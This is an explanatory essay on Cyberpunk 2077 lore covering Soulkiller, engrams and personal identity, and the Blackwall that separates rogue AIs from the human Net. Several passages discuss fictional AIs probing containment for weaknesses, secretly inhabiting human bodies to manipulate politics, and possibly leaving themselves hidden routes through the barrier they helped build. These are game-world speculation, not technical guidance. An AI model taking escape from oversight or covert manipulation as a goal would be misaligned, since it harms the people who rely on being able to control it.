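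TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling devices, cites the crash to explain why characters in *Cyberpunk 2077* pass data by hand instead of by wire, using shards, small storage chips that they plug into their heads. It describes the network of 2077 as a collection of guarded private areas, isolated subnets and corporate data centres. These were no longer completely separate, however, because netrunners could also hack over the air.

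## Soulkiller and how Alt Cunningham became an AI

The AIs in the ruined Net include some that began as military weapons and others, called ghosts, that began as human beings. The most powerful ghost is Alt Cunningham, who wrote Soulkiller, the program that creates them.

Alt was Night City's best netrunner in the 2000s and 2010s. She and Rache Bartmoss ran the Pacifica region of the Net together soon after it formed, and she later said her best memories of netrunning were from that time. The 1990 rulebook gives her an Intelligence of 10, the normal maximum for a human character and two points below an AI's. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, a mysterious corporation called ITS poached her for her unusual gift with software. Her boyfriend, Johnny Silverhand, did not know what she was working on.

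### From container to prison

According to the Cyberpunk Wiki's *Never Fade Away*, an article on the adventure that tells her story, Alt first wrote a harmless program to contain artificial personalities, with no intention of making a weapon. She then discovered that the program could also hold a living person's mind and move it out of the body and back, so a netrunner could explore the Net without their body and then return to it. The wiki describes this as "essentially creating immortality", presumably because a mind that can live elsewhere needn't die with its body.

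ITS wanted a trap, so its version removed the mind, killed the body and kept the mind imprisoned indefinitely instead of returning it. *Cyberpunk 2077 Without Secrets*, a guide Belda wrote shortly before the video game came out, describes the process using the *Cyberpunk 2020* rulebook. Soulkiller traces whoever is hacking the system, copies their psyche into the computer's memory, and then destroys the body. Ordinary Black ICE could already kill an intruder, but Soulkiller also gave the company a prisoner who presumably still knew everything the intruder had known.

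The program could not leave the computer it ran on, so it only caught people who came to it. Arasaka wanted a version that would search the Net by itself and attack the company's enemies, and was already developing one in 2013 when it decided to kidnap Alt. In the *Cyberpunk 2077* database, Arasaka steals Soulkiller, but in the older story it kidnaps Alt and makes her rebuild the program from memory.

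### The kidnapping and the rescue

*Never Fade Away* is an adventure for four players that R. Talsorian printed in the first rulebook in 1988 and again in 1990 and 2020. It is set on 15 and 16 April 2013. Three people in gang colours attack Johnny and Alt behind a nightclub after a concert, leave him for dead and kidnap her. Thompson, a journalist who has been watching, gets Johnny to a clinic and explains that the attackers were professionals hired by Arasaka. They meant Johnny's death to look like a typical street killing and draw attention away from the kidnapping. Johnny hires two mercenaries, Rogue and Santiago, for 30,000 eurobucks, the setting's currency. Thompson thinks Soulkiller can run only on the mainframe in Arasaka's local facility, so they plan to attack the building.

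Meanwhile, Alt is working inside that mainframe, and her body lies on a couch in the office of Toshiro, an Arasaka executive. Arasaka's netrunners watch everything she does. She expects the company to test the finished program on her, so she hides an override in the machine that may let her escape.

Johnny's plan is a concert outside the building, with free beer. The guards panic and fire into the crowd, and more than six thousand fans storm the lobby. Rogue sends explosives up in a lift to the executive floor, and she, Thompson and Johnny follow on top of the other lifts. Toshiro sees that he is running out of time. When his technicians tell him the program is ready, he uses it on Alt.

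Soulkiller takes Alt's mind out of her body but fails to imprison it. Loose in the mainframe, she diverts money from the personal accounts of Saburo Arasaka, the head of the company, and wipes Soulkiller's code. She kills the three netrunners and burns out the bodyguard's artificial eyes with the room's lasers. Astonished, Toshiro compliments her. As she starts to transfer her mind back into her body, the explosives go off, and Toshiro throws himself to the floor and accidentally disconnects her. Johnny finds her lifeless, shoots Toshiro and carries her body away, while Alt screams silently inside the mainframe.

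Alt had already rescued herself when the rescue party's explosives broke her connection and killed her. Her body must still have been usable, or she would have had nothing to return to, so the broken connection left her a disembodied mind. The 1988 book lets the gamemaster save her by plugging her back into the machine. The wiki treats this as non-canon, but it fits the original story, in which Alt's mind is elsewhere and could still return to her body.

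### The war and the Ghost World

Soon afterwards Alt contacted Johnny, told him she was in Arasaka Tower and asked him not to come after her. The wiki doesn't explain how she got out. By the Fourth Corporate War she was free enough for Militech to ask for her help. Arasaka had Soulkiller again, even though she had wiped the code.

According to the Cyberpunk Wiki's article on Morgan Blackhand, a mercenary who led Militech's covert team, Arasaka finished version 2.5 of Soulkiller in March 2022. Militech asked Bartmoss for help before it asked Alt, and Blackhand had to stop him from retaliating against the company for asking. Alt agreed because she hoped for revenge on Arasaka, and she persuaded Bartmoss to help. Bartmoss located the master program the next month. Arasaka killed him on 6 May, although Blackhand had sent people to protect him.

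The wiki's biography of Alt puts Militech's request in 2021, based on the *RED* rulebook, and calls the program version 2.0. The Blackhand article relies on a 1997 *Firestorm* book, so R. Talsorian may have moved the event. On either date, Alt had a part in the DataKrash. She brought Bartmoss into the fight that got him killed, and his death set off the R.A.B.I.D.S., though she never asked him to release them.

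Arasaka later captured Alt and forced her to develop Soulkiller 3.0. Belda describes the program at this stage as forming "a strange hybrid" with her digitised mind, although the wiki treats Alt and Soulkiller as separate.

In August 2023 Militech sent several teams into Arasaka's towers to destroy Arasaka's information on Soulkiller and to take or destroy a database called Reliquary. Johnny led one of the teams, hoping to rescue Alt, though his team was a decoy. Spider Murphy reached Alt, told her that Bartmoss was dead and downloaded her into a memory core. Alt gave Murphy a piece of Soulkiller to use if needed. Then Adam Smasher, a cyborg mercenary who usually worked for Arasaka, ambushed the team with two squads of troops. Murphy scattered Alt into the Net, hoping to retrieve her someday.

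The DataKrash had begun the year before, so Murphy sent Alt into a network full of R.A.B.I.D.S. and escaped weapons. She survived, and over the following years set up a refuge for Soulkiller's other victims, the Ghost World, which the wiki calls "Ghost Town". Rumours placed it on a server in Night City or in the far north of Canada. It eventually settled in the ruins of Hong Kong, where a plague had wiped out the population. The wiki's source is a countdown that R. Talsorian ran on Twitter, so the story is official, although it comes from promotional material.

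A dead city makes sense for such a refuge, because nobody was left to claim the computers or switch them off. Someone would still have had to keep the power on, and the wiki doesn't explain who.

In *Cyberpunk 2077*, however, Johnny mentions during the quest set in 2013 that Alt built "Ghost City" for Kang Tao, a Chinese arms company. That would mean she built it while alive, a decade before the refuge. It may be a different place with a similar name, or the video game may have changed the history.

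### What *Cyberpunk 2077* changed

V learns what happened in 2013 by reliving Johnny's memories. The Voodoo Boys want to lure Alt out from behind the Blackwall and think Johnny will be good bait. Fextralife's *Transmission* describes how V gets into an ice bath and enters cyberspace, after which the player controls Johnny in his memories. The outline in GameWith's *Cyberpunk 2077* follows the printed adventure closely at first. Johnny is attacked, wakes up at a clinic, finds Rogue at a bar called the Atlantis and fights his way out past Arasaka's agents.

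The printed story shifts between the points of view of Johnny, Alt and others. In Cyberpunk 2077, the player sees these events through Johnny's eyes and so can't watch Alt hide the override or defeat her captors inside the mainframe. Her victory was the most surprising part of the original, and without it she is mainly a woman Johnny fails to save.

After the memories, the AI that V and Johnny know as Alt takes them to a safe place behind the Blackwall and tells them that she uses Alt's "engramatic data" but is not Alt. According to the wiki, she explains that Johnny disconnected Alt's body while her mind was still in the Net. Alt's consciousness died with her body, but the engram stayed in the Net and kept Alt's image to protect itself from the madness that overtakes AIs after a long time there.

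| | The printed *Never Fade Away* | *Cyberpunk 2077* |
|---|---|---|
| Point of view | Several characters, including Alt | Johnny's memories |
| Who disconnects Alt | Toshiro, by accident | Johnny |
| What remains in the machine | Alt's mind, cut off on its way back to her body | An engram, while Alt's consciousness dies |
| What she does next | Contacts Johnny and later joins the fight against Arasaka | Lives beyond the Blackwall and denies being Alt |

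The wiki's biography of Alt mixes the tabletop and video game versions of her death. In its account of 2013, Toshiro disconnects her mind from her body, and Johnny then kills her by disconnecting her from the mainframe. The scene-by-scene summary is a better guide to the tabletop game, and in it Toshiro is responsible for her death. In the video game, Johnny causes her death and later avenges it.

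The game's database gives another account, in which Alt "was forced to escape into cyberspace" and living beyond the Blackwall changed her so much that she is now more like a rogue AI than a human being. This implies that the AI is Alt, altered by decades among other AIs. The AI herself says she was never Alt. She is better placed to know than whoever wrote the entry, but she also has a reason to deny being Alt. When Johnny first asks for help, she doesn't see V's situation as her problem, and if she isn't Alt, she owes him nothing for their shared past.

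### How Arasaka turned Soulkiller into a product

By 2077 Arasaka was selling a service based on Soulkiller, which it had forced Alt to build. The service, a programme called Secure Your Soul run by Saburo Arasaka, uses a modified version of Soulkiller to make engrams of famous people and anyone else who can pay. The Cyberpunk Wiki's *Secure Your Soul* lists politicians, religious leaders, artists and members of governments among the programme's clients. One client is Leendert Tvagers, a writer from Amsterdam.

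Mikoshi, Arasaka's store of engrams, is named after the portable shrine that carries a god in a Shinto procession. It keeps the engrams under Arasaka's control and protects them from the interference that Alt's engram had to withstand alone because Mikoshi didn't exist in 2013. Its main access point is beneath Arasaka Tower in Night City, so Alt needs V's help to get in. Once inside, she absorbs the engrams.

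The ultimate goal of Secure Your Soul is to use the Relic to transfer an engram into a living host. This restores the ability to return a mind to a body, which ITS had removed from Alt's program, but the body is now somebody else's. V's experience suggests that the host's own mind doesn't survive.

An Arasaka subsidiary, SYS Labs, extracts personality and other data from the engrams of important clients, and Arasaka's managers consider it vital that clients never find out. The clients include politicians and religious leaders, so the company gathers intelligence from people who pay for the service. TV Tropes notes that in one ending Hanako Arasaka, Saburo's daughter, secures V a place in the programme, which is a generous offer by the company's standards.

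### Is an engram the person or a copy?

Arasaka's customers presumably buy an engram because they believe it will be them. If it is only a copy, they die anyway and somebody else gets the new body. The games contain evidence for both views.

The best evidence that the person survives comes from the oldest version of the story. Alt's first program moved a mind out of the body and back, and nobody in the story would have doubted that the woman who woke up was Alt. Her ghost also behaves as she might have. It warns Johnny to stay away, wants revenge on Arasaka and looks after Soulkiller's other victims. *The World is a Maze of Illusions* (Moyzhes and Sebag, 2025), a peer-reviewed article on religion in the video game, says in passing that Alt's consciousness, like Johnny's, "persists beyond death", but it doesn't discuss whether the survivor is the same person.

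The AI herself, however, says that she is not Alt. The *Cyberpunk 2020* rulebook, as Belda reports it, also favours the view that she is a copy. Soulkiller copies the mind before it destroys the body, so the hacker and the engram briefly both exist. Many descriptions of the video game also imply a copy. In The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk 2077*, the Relic holds a "digital replica" of Johnny, and the AI is "patterned after" his dead girlfriend. Gamepressure's *Cyberpunk 2077* calls Alt a copy of the original netrunner. CD Projekt Red, advertising a collector's set with a model of the Relic, jokes about a "long-dead rockerboy engram". None of these writers was trying to settle the question, so their choice of words is only weak evidence.

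Saburo Arasaka provides the clearest test of whether an engram is the person it was made from. He is a client of his own programme, so an engram of him already exists when his son Yorinobu murders him on the night of V's theft. In the ending in which V sides with Hanako, the engram takes over Yorinobu's body, and Saburo appears to be back in charge of the company. But the murder doesn't change the engram, so if it wasn't Saburo while the old man was alive, it's hard to see how his death could have turned it into him.

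The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a very similar pair of cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a machine scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars, so he seems to have travelled there. In the other, the machine leaves him alive for a few more days, and he can talk to the replica, who now seems to be someone else. Parfit concluded that he shouldn't care whether the replica was really him, because what matters is that someone has the right psychological connections to him, such as his memories, intentions and character. He thought having a replica was about as good as ordinary survival.

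Johnny resembles Parfit's traveller to Mars, because Soulkiller left no living Johnny to compare him with. But the copying was essentially the same for Johnny as for Saburo, so if Saburo's engram is a copy, Johnny's is too. Johnny looks like a survivor mainly because the original is dead. On Parfit's view, this is less bad for Johnny than it sounds, since someone with his memories is still around to pursue his grudges. The AI made from Alt would probably disagree, because by her account Alt's consciousness ended, and keeping the data didn't save it.

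Johnny is a copy, but he is still a person. He agrees not to take over V's mind while V pursues Johnny's vendetta against Arasaka. He can argue, and he can keep or break a promise. Storing someone like that as company data is hard to defend, whether or not he is the man who died in 2023.

It's less certain that Johnny's engram is an accurate copy. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction states as fact that Johnny detonated the nuclear bomb in Arasaka's headquarters. In the tabletop version, his team is a decoy, and Blackhand is last seen before the mission ends carrying a heavy suitcase downstairs. Nobody knows what he did with it. If the tabletop version is right, Johnny's memories of his most famous act are wrong. Living people misremember too, and a rock star might well exaggerate his part. But Arasaka had the engram for more than fifty years, and a company that can extract data from a mind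 might also be able to change it.

The only report of what the writers think is second-hand. In the Steam thread *Question about Soulkiller*, Rtogo (2024) asked whether the program copies a mind or transfers it. One player answered that it makes a copy and kills the original. Another replied that the game leaves this open on purpose, and that a writer had apparently said it explores transhumanism, the use of technology to move beyond human limits, without reaching a conclusion. The player didn't name the writer or give a source. The game is consistent with this account, since its database describes the AI as a changed Alt while the AI denies being Alt. However, writers working on different parts of a large game could also have produced that contradiction by accident.

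V soon has to face the question, because the cure that Alt proposes uses Soulkiller. Alt says plainly that she would turn V into an engram, which kills V, and then write the engram back into V's body over Johnny's. If an engram is only a copy, V dies at that point, and the V who returns is a new person with V's memories. The player keeps controlling V through the procedure with no change of character, so the game at least feels as if V has survived.

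## What the Blackwall is and who built it

The Blackwall is the barrier between the old web, where Alt Cunningham, the other ghosts and the escaped military AIs live, and a separate network meant to be safe for users, though slower and smaller. NetWatch set out to contain the old web and create the new network because nobody could switch the old one off. Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz, the quest director of *Cyberpunk 2077*, told TheGamer that this was because "there were too many servers across the world."

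Unlike the air-gapped networks that people relied on in 2045, a wall like the Blackwall lets people share a network again, provided that something inspects whatever tries to get through and recognises the AIs.

### An AI that works as a firewall

The database in *Cyberpunk 2077* describes the Blackwall as an AI with one job. Destructoid calls it a firewall, which in ordinary computing is a filter that checks traffic against a set of rules, and the Cyberpunk Wiki lists it under ICE. But the wiki's article on the Blackwall, which the Chinese fan guide *最后防线——黑墙* reproduces, describes it as "masquerading as ICE", so a netrunner who came across it would presumably take it for an unusually strong security program.

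According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, the AI partitions the contaminated parts of the Net with Black ICE. The wiki doesn't explain the mechanism, but the AI probably decides what counts as a rogue and the Black ICE attacks it.

According to the wiki's article on the Blackwall, the wall keeps out any rogue AI "it can identify". It has an easier task than NetWatch's old patrols did because it covers one border instead of the whole Net, but it still has to recognize rogues in disguise. It also can't do anything about a rogue that was already hiding on the human side when the wall went up.

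It isn't clear what kind of mind the Blackwall has. Because it has a single task, it sounds like a dedicated heuristic controller, the simplest of the wiki's five types of AI. That would be reassuring, since such an AI would be unlikely to pursue other goals. But the database describes the Blackwall as powerful, and a very simple mind would have trouble recognising clever ones.

According to the wiki, the border often cuts a system in half instead of following the edges of the old networks, and this has led to stories of haunted data. The wiki gives no example, but a company might find that its old files change when nobody on its side has touched them.

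### What it does to people

The Blackwall stops humans as well as AIs. Tomaszkiewicz said that going to it "is like suicide" and that no netrunner who tried to breach it had ever come back. They probably died of fried synapses, which the wiki's article on ICE describes as a risk for netrunners who fail to cut through very thick ICE. According to TV Tropes, the Old Net is so overwhelming that an unprepared visitor can go mad or develop cyberpsychosis, a violent breakdown linked to implants, even if no AI interferes. Since nobody returns, people in the setting can't easily tell whether the wall or something behind it killed a missing netrunner.

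One recording in the game comes close to showing what the Blackwall does to a person. V buys an illegal braindance, a recording of someone's experiences that a viewer can relive, made while a gang was cutting up a man for his implants. According to TV Tropes, players who examine the visual layer can discover that the victim was a netrunner and that the gang had connected him directly to the Blackwall. The recording stops before the worst of it, and the gang was already murdering him in another way, so it doesn't show what the wall alone would have done to him.

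Before Cyberpunk 2077 was released, Wallace reported that V would be one of the first people to come back from the other side of the Blackwall, which made the crossing sound like a great feat of netrunning. In the game, Alt brings V across to her safe place, so the player never learns what the wall does to someone who arrives uninvited. The wall also need not look the same to everyone, because each netrunner sees cyberspace through their own symbols.

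### Did NetWatch build it alone?

The game's database credits only NetWatch with building the Blackwall. Its entry on the Blackwall, which *最后防线——黑墙* reproduces in the game's Chinese translation, gives more detail than its entry on AI. According to the Blackwall entry, attempts to rebuild the Net had failed, and the AIs had started to threaten companies, usually the ones that had made them. NetWatch decided to abandon the effort, and dozens of its best netrunners created the wall, which appeared without warning. The entry doesn't give a year, but its beginning agrees with R. Talsorian Games' 2019 account, in which NetWatch tries to repair the Net and gives up.

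According to the wiki's article on the Blackwall, however, NetWatch secretly began the project in 2044 with help from "the Transcendentals and the Ghosts". The Transcendentals are presumably Bartmoss's regional minds, and the Ghosts are Soulkiller's victims. The wiki's article on NetWatch, which another Chinese guide (*賽博朋克網警*) reproduces, adds that NetWatch oversaw the new city networks in the 2030s and 2040s and during this work contacted AIs that had survived the R.A.B.I.D.S. The project appeared in no official records, and people knew it only as "the Black Wall".

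Neither article cites a book or a game for this story. The Cyberpunk Wiki's timeline relies heavily on the *RED* rulebook for those years, but its entry for 2044 doesn't mention a wall. No official text found so far confirms the date or names the helpers. The story probably comes from a tabletop book, since transcendentals and ghosts are the tabletop game's types of AI, and a secret project that began in 2044 would make a good rumour for a game set in 2045. This is only a guess, and the story remains a fan-written claim until someone identifies the book.

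A vaguer version of the claim has better support. The wiki cites *Cyberpunk 2077* for persistent rumours that AIs helped build the wall, although it cites the game as a whole and not a particular scene. TheGamer similarly reported that some people believe NetWatch succeeded only because the AIs let it. So the suspicion seems to be part of the video game's world, while the year and the names come from somewhere else.

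The two accounts may be compatible. NetWatch's netrunners could have designed the wall with outside advice, and an organisation that kept the project out of its own records would not have admitted that. But the database entry accuses NetWatch of killing hackers and concealing attacks, so its author would surely have mentioned a secret deal with AIs too, unless the author didn't know of one or it never happened.

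The Transcendentals are the weakest part of the 2044 story. According to TheGamer, most people can't communicate with them, and nobody has proved that they exist. Bartmoss reported that Europa, the mind of the European region, had not communicated with anyone for at least two years. He suspected that it was trying to escape the Net or talk to aliens. If NetWatch did recruit such minds, Bartmoss was right about them and Spider Murphy was wrong, but an uncited sentence is weak evidence for that.

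The ghosts make more plausible partners. They used to be human, so NetWatch could negotiate with them, and they had good reasons to want a wall. The R.A.B.I.D.S. and the military AIs were presumably dangerous to them too, and a wall would also have kept NetWatch and the corporations away from refuges like Alt's Ghost World. But it would have left the ghosts on the same side as the military AIs, so they would still have needed defences of their own.

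If NetWatch built the Blackwall alone, it should understand the wall better than anyone else does, and any weakness is a mistake or something that developed later. If AIs helped, some of those behind the wall know its design as well as NetWatch does. They may have influenced where the border runs and what can pass, and could have left a way through for themselves. They needn't have been planning an attack, since a ghost might only want to reach people it once knew.

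The Blackwall might hold partly because some powerful AIs want it to, and they could change their minds. NetWatch would then depend on their goodwill without being able to say so in public. This would explain why Alt brings V across so easily, but she might also be strong enough to get through without anyone's permission.

### What the wall costs

The greatest loss is the contents of the Old Net. According to the wiki, humanity gave up "invaluable resources and knowledge" to keep the Net safe, and Tomaszkiewicz mentioned a lot of data and old programs beyond the Blackwall. Nobody knows how much of it is still usable after the DataKrash.

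The wall's sudden appearance also killed netrunners caught on the wrong side, who could neither disconnect safely nor survive in cyberspace indefinitely. According to the database, this suited NetWatch, which got rid of a threat from AIs and some troublesome hackers at the same time. TV Tropes takes the passage to mean that NetWatch did it deliberately. NetWatch could have warned people, but a warning might also have sent AIs rushing for the border, which would excuse the secrecy if NetWatch had not benefited from the deaths.

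The database mentions another sacrifice, the great technical advances that self-aware AI would have made possible. This looks exaggerated, since according to the wiki, AIs under corporate and government control are part of daily life again by 2077. The Soviet Union has one called Geroi working on its most pressing problems, an AI named Virginia Granchester has written some of the most admired books of the age, and another has made a Night City taxi company more profitable than ever. Perhaps the entry refers to the AIs of the Old Net, which have had decades to develop without supervision. Tomaszkiewicz said that nobody really knows how advanced they are.

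To make up for what the Blackwall took away, NetWatch created new tools that gave it more access to the Net than it had ever had. The database describes it as a European security company that grew into an international organisation with corporate sponsors. Besides maintaining the Blackwall, its agents protect corporate data fortresses, arrest netrunners and hunt "unlicensed" AIs. The word implies that someone issues licences, and NetWatch's corporate sponsors probably have little trouble getting them.

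Ordinary users feel this power too. According to the database entry on NetWatch, everyone on the Net receives its security rules, and as soon as a user breaks one, a keen new recruit at the nearest branch opens a file on them. The entry is satire, but the complaint is fair. People accept the policing because they fear the AIs, and NetWatch has most of the information about how dangerous the AIs are.

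The Voodoo Boys, a netrunner gang that Tomaszkiewicz called one of the most sophisticated in the city, want the wall gone. Sources give different reasons. Tomaszkiewicz said they want to see what is on the other side because of the data there. Wallace wrote that they expect free AIs to help them dominate the Net and beat NetWatch. According to the wiki, they believe the AIs will help humanity. A gang could easily hold all these views, with recruits believing the noblest one and leaders the others.

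The Voodoo Boys also have a more interesting argument, that the wall will fail whatever anyone does, since it is an AI and could go rogue itself. They hope to befriend the AIs before then by removing the wall for them. But even if the wall is certain to fail someday, removing it early takes away years that people could use to prepare. The plan also requires the AIs to remember the favour and care about it. Alt, who was once human, sees no obligation to Johnny, so the gang has little reason to expect gratitude from a mutated weapon.

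According to Wallace, NetWatch says it doesn't want history to repeat itself. He judged both NetWatch and the Voodoo Boys dangerous to the world, which seems right, although the Voodoo Boys are risking more lives.

### How well it holds

V hears about the wall's condition from Bryce Mosley, a NetWatch agent. Placide, one of the Voodoo Boys, sends V to the Grand Imperial Mall to deal with him. Destructoid explains that Mosley is there to infiltrate the Voodoo Boys' network and has promised a local gang, the Animals, control of the mall in return for protection. Placide has secretly put a virus in V that will wipe out the agents connected to Mosley when V reaches him. V is expendable, and has to decide whether to believe Mosley or the Voodoo Boys.

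Mosley asks V how many attacks from behind the Blackwall NetWatch neutralised the previous year, but never gives the number. He says people imagine the Blackwall as a great border wall that will protect humanity forever, when it is more like a "torn-open trash bag taped over a busted window".

Mosley has a reason to exaggerate, because he wants V to think that NetWatch's work is vital and that the Voodoo Boys are reckless. But he also admits that his employer's main achievement is flimsy, which NetWatch would not want a mercenary to repeat. His remark is good evidence that agents don't trust the wall to work by itself. It doesn't show how often the wall fails, because he mentions only attacks that NetWatch neutralised.

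The database mentions mysterious attacks in cyberspace, including some that NetWatch's agents failed to hush up in time. These attacks suggest that the Blackwall is less solid than people think, though corporate publicity has for years presented it as humanity's last line of defence and the agents as the people's protectors. If agents routinely conceal attacks, the public hears about only some of them, and its confidence depends on NetWatch's secrecy as much as on the wall.

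The wiki also reports that the rogue AIs constantly probe the wall for weaknesses. This suggests that they have no easy way out, but they can keep trying after each failure and may learn from it, so the wall has to stop nearly every attempt. The wall might learn from the attempts too, which would leave NetWatch relying on a barrier whose abilities keep growing. TV Tropes describes NetWatch as treating the wall as a stopgap, but neither it nor the wiki mentions a replacement.

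Alt gives V another explanation for why the AIs have not done more harm. She says that they desperately want a physical "platform" from which to act in the real world, and that current technology is too primitive to provide one on a large scale. If she is right, the limits of human engineering have held the AIs back along with the Blackwall. Alt adds that "this will not last".

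## How people and AIs get through the Blackwall

The rogue AIs keep testing the Blackwall, but in the breaches that *Cyberpunk 2077* shows in any detail, people open it, usually because they want an ally or a weapon from the Old Net.

### The Voodoo Boys use V as bait

The Voodoo Boys can't fetch Alt Cunningham from the Old Net, so the gang's leader, Brigitte, uses Johnny Silverhand's engram to lure her. V agrees, hoping Alt can get Johnny out of V's head.

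V first has to do the gang's job at the Grand Imperial Mall. Bryce Mosley has locked two of the gang's netrunners in stasis there, and he offers to remove Placide's hidden virus from V if V changes sides. Destructoid's *Should you side with NetWatch or Voodoo Boys in Cyberpunk 2077?* covers the outcomes of both choices.

If V accepts, Mosley removes the virus and secretly installs a tracker. Brigitte calms the furious Placide, and the gang goes ahead with the contact. NetWatch attacks while V is talking to Alt. Alt saves V, but every Voodoo Boy connected at the time dies. V wakes up to face Placide and the rest of the gang in person.

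If V sticks with Placide, V overpowers Mosley and plugs into him, and Placide triggers the virus. It kills Mosley and all the agents on his local network, and V survives only because of the Relic. The gang then arranges the same meeting with Alt. Afterwards Brigitte admits that the gang has been using V all along, and V can walk away or fight them.

V reaches Alt in both versions, which makes Mosley's behaviour odd. NetWatch exists to prevent this kind of contact, yet he sends V back to a gang he knows is attempting it. He may not have known how soon it would happen. If he did know, he accepted a breach to catch the gang's netrunners while they were connected. Siding with him probably still protects the wall better, since NetWatch can replace a few agents more easily than the gang can replace the people who know how to reach Alt.

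The Voodoo Boys gain very little from the meeting. They wanted grateful AIs and the data of the Old Net, but Alt makes her bargain with V. No AI escapes during the meeting. The danger is that V agrees to let Alt into Mikoshi, which is on the human side of the wall.

### Maelstrom and the people with blue eyes

Maelstrom is a Night City gang whose members replace as much of their bodies as they can with machinery. The Cyberpunk Wiki lists it among the groups that illegally tamper with rogue AIs. One member tried to download an AI into their own brain and became a cyberpsycho, according to GamesRadar+'s *Phantom Liberty players think they've found a tease for Cyberpunk 2077's sequel*. A cyberpsycho is a danger to everyone nearby, so the attempt put other people at risk too.

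It isn't clear that the AI ever arrived. A failed attempt to load a program that size could wreck a brain without leaving a working AI in it, and heavy implants can cause cyberpsychosis without any AI. GamesRadar+ reports one fan's theory that cyberpsychosis in general is a glimpse of AIs taking people over, but that seems unlikely, because cyberpsychosis was in the tabletop game long before the Blackwall was, and its victims include people who never go near the Old Net.

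The wiki also names Night Corp, the company behind much of Night City's infrastructure, as one of the groups that tamper with rogue AIs. It cites *Cyberpunk 2077* but no particular scene, so this claim still needs checking. The same passage mentions what it calls urban legends about "blue eyed people", rogue AIs who have taken over human bodies and secretly manipulate politics and finance at the highest level.

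The game contains hints that the legend is true but never confirms it. In one side story, Jefferson Peralez, a candidate for mayor, hires V, who finds out that somebody has been spying on Peralez and his wife and altering their memories. V never learns who is responsible. Johnny suspects rogue AIs but has no proof. A man with glowing blue eyes watches V's last conversation with Peralez, and in one of the endings the same man hires V for a job in space.

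The man could be an ordinary human taking instructions from somebody else, since artificial eyes in Night City often glow blue when the owner is making a call or transferring money. Corporations also have plenty of their own reasons to rewrite a politician's memory, so rogue AIs from the Old Net need not be involved.

If the legend is true, the breach it describes would be the worst, since some AIs would already have bodies and influence, and nobody would know who had let them out. But the only evidence for it is a rumour, Johnny's guess and an unidentified man.

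### Songbird and the president's weapon

*Phantom Liberty* has the best-documented breach, and a government is responsible for it. Song So Mi, code-named Songbird, is a netrunner for the New United States and an aide to its president, Rosalind Myers. Solomon Reed, an agent of the Federal Intelligence Agency (FIA), caught her hacking and made her choose between leaving her friends and family to work for the agency and going to NetWatch as a prisoner. The Cyberpunk Wiki understates this when it says that she "caught the attention" of the FIA, which soon recruited her.

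The FIA used the threat of NetWatch, which guards the Blackwall, to recruit So Mi. President Myers then had surgeons fit her with implants against her will, to make her a link between the Old Net and the physical world. Myers ordered So Mi to probe the Blackwall, which international law forbids, and made her break through it.

The story is vaguer about how the link works. So Mi reaches through the wall and can then attack people and machines with a power that ordinary netrunners don't have. Early in the expansion she shows V what she can do by switching off Johnny. Myers uses this power as a weapon, but the AIs use the connection too, and each dive lets them do more damage to So Mi's mind.

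So Mi decides to escape. She calls V and says that somebody has hacked President Myers's aircraft and it is about to crash in Dogtown, a lawless district controlled by the warlord Kurt Hansen. She offers to help with the Relic if V rescues Myers. V gets the president to safety, but So Mi vanishes. Myers sends V to Reed, a sleeper agent living in Night City, who recruits another agent, Alex, and a netrunner called Slider to find So Mi.

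Slider, who has been hired to trace a missing woman, gets through to So Mi and realises that she has been going beyond the Blackwall to talk to V. The Blackwall overwhelms him and he dies.

When V meets So Mi at Hansen's party, So Mi explains what is happening to her mind. She says the Neural Matrix, a device Hansen owns, can cure both her and V. Reed and V work out that she arranged the plane crash as part of a deal with Hansen, and she later admits it. She is a victim of the president, but she was willing to crash a plane with other people on board.

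V then has to choose between So Mi and Reed. VULKK's *The Killing Moon Walkthrough* (2023) covers the branch in which V helps So Mi. She plans to take a shuttle to the Moon, where she has contacts who can use the Neural Matrix to make a cure. Government troops attack the spaceport, and she has to fight them with the power that is killing her. Badly weakened, she confesses that the matrix works only once and that she always meant to use it on herself. V can hand her over to Reed or kill Reed and put her on the shuttle.

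Songbird's lie is hard to condemn, given what she was running from. But V was dying too, and Songbird exploited that much as the Voodoo Boys did.

If V sides with Reed, V tries to stun Songbird, who realises what V is doing. According to VULKK's *Cyberpunk 2077 Black Steel in the Hour of Chaos Guide* (2024), she loses control of her mind and becomes a cyberpsycho. MaxTac, the police squad that deals with cyberpsychos, captures her, but she escapes again when Reed and V attack the convoy moving her.

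Descriptions of So Mi's condition often blame "the Blackwall", as when the German games site MeinMMO calls her "controlled by the Blackwall". This is probably shorthand for the AIs behind the wall, whom So Mi blames when she talks to V. Taken literally, it would mean that the wall's own AI had turned on people, as the Voodoo Boys predict it will. So Mi also still has some control over herself. At the end she can explain what Myers did to her and ask V to kill her before the government gets her back.

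V can do as So Mi asks or hand her over to Reed, who promises to help her. Handing her over gets V a cure, but the operation deletes Johnny, leaves V in a coma for two years and damages V too badly to ever use combat implants again. By then Reed has a desk job and no news of So Mi, but he presumes she still works for Myers. If he is right, the president again has a way through the Blackwall, and nobody outside the government can check how she uses it.

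### Cynosure and the Cerberus

After the ambush, So Mi runs to Cynosure, a disused underground Militech site, because she can connect to the Blackwall there. V finds her by following the Blackwall traces she leaves from the wrecked truck to the entrance, according to VULKK's *Somewhat Damaged Walkthrough* (2023).

Cynosure is much older than the Blackwall. According to MeinMMO, Militech was working there around 2010, 67 years before the events of the game, on a tool that its netrunners could use in the depths of the Net. The Nerd Stash's *How to Complete Somewhat Damaged in Cyberpunk 2077 Phantom Liberty* reports that Johnny calls the place the "Cyberspace equivalent of a nuke". The equipment Militech left behind would make it possible to get past the Blackwall, although Militech wasn't trying to do this, since the wall didn't exist yet.

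MeinMMO says Militech closed the site after the DataKrash "in 2060". The DataKrash actually began in 2022. Perhaps 2060 is the year the site closed, since the same article also gives it as the end of the robot's working life.

The robot is the Militech Cerberus, a heavy machine with six legs. Militech built it for maintenance in places where people couldn't work, and its armour withstands radiation and electromagnetic discharges. It could also operate together with an AI. In 2010 that AI can't have been self-aware, because the first self-aware AI appeared in 2013. The ability to work with an AI presumably made the robot easy to take over. The Cerberus hunts V through Cynosure and kills on contact, and V can't damage it.

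Accounts differ on who controls the machine. MeinMMO states as fact that a rogue AI from behind the Blackwall has taken over its systems, while GamesRadar+ says So Mi sets it on V. The game only implies that an AI is in control, and the two explanations are similar, since So Mi and the AIs are connected by this point. Either way, a machine that Militech designed for repairs is used to kill.

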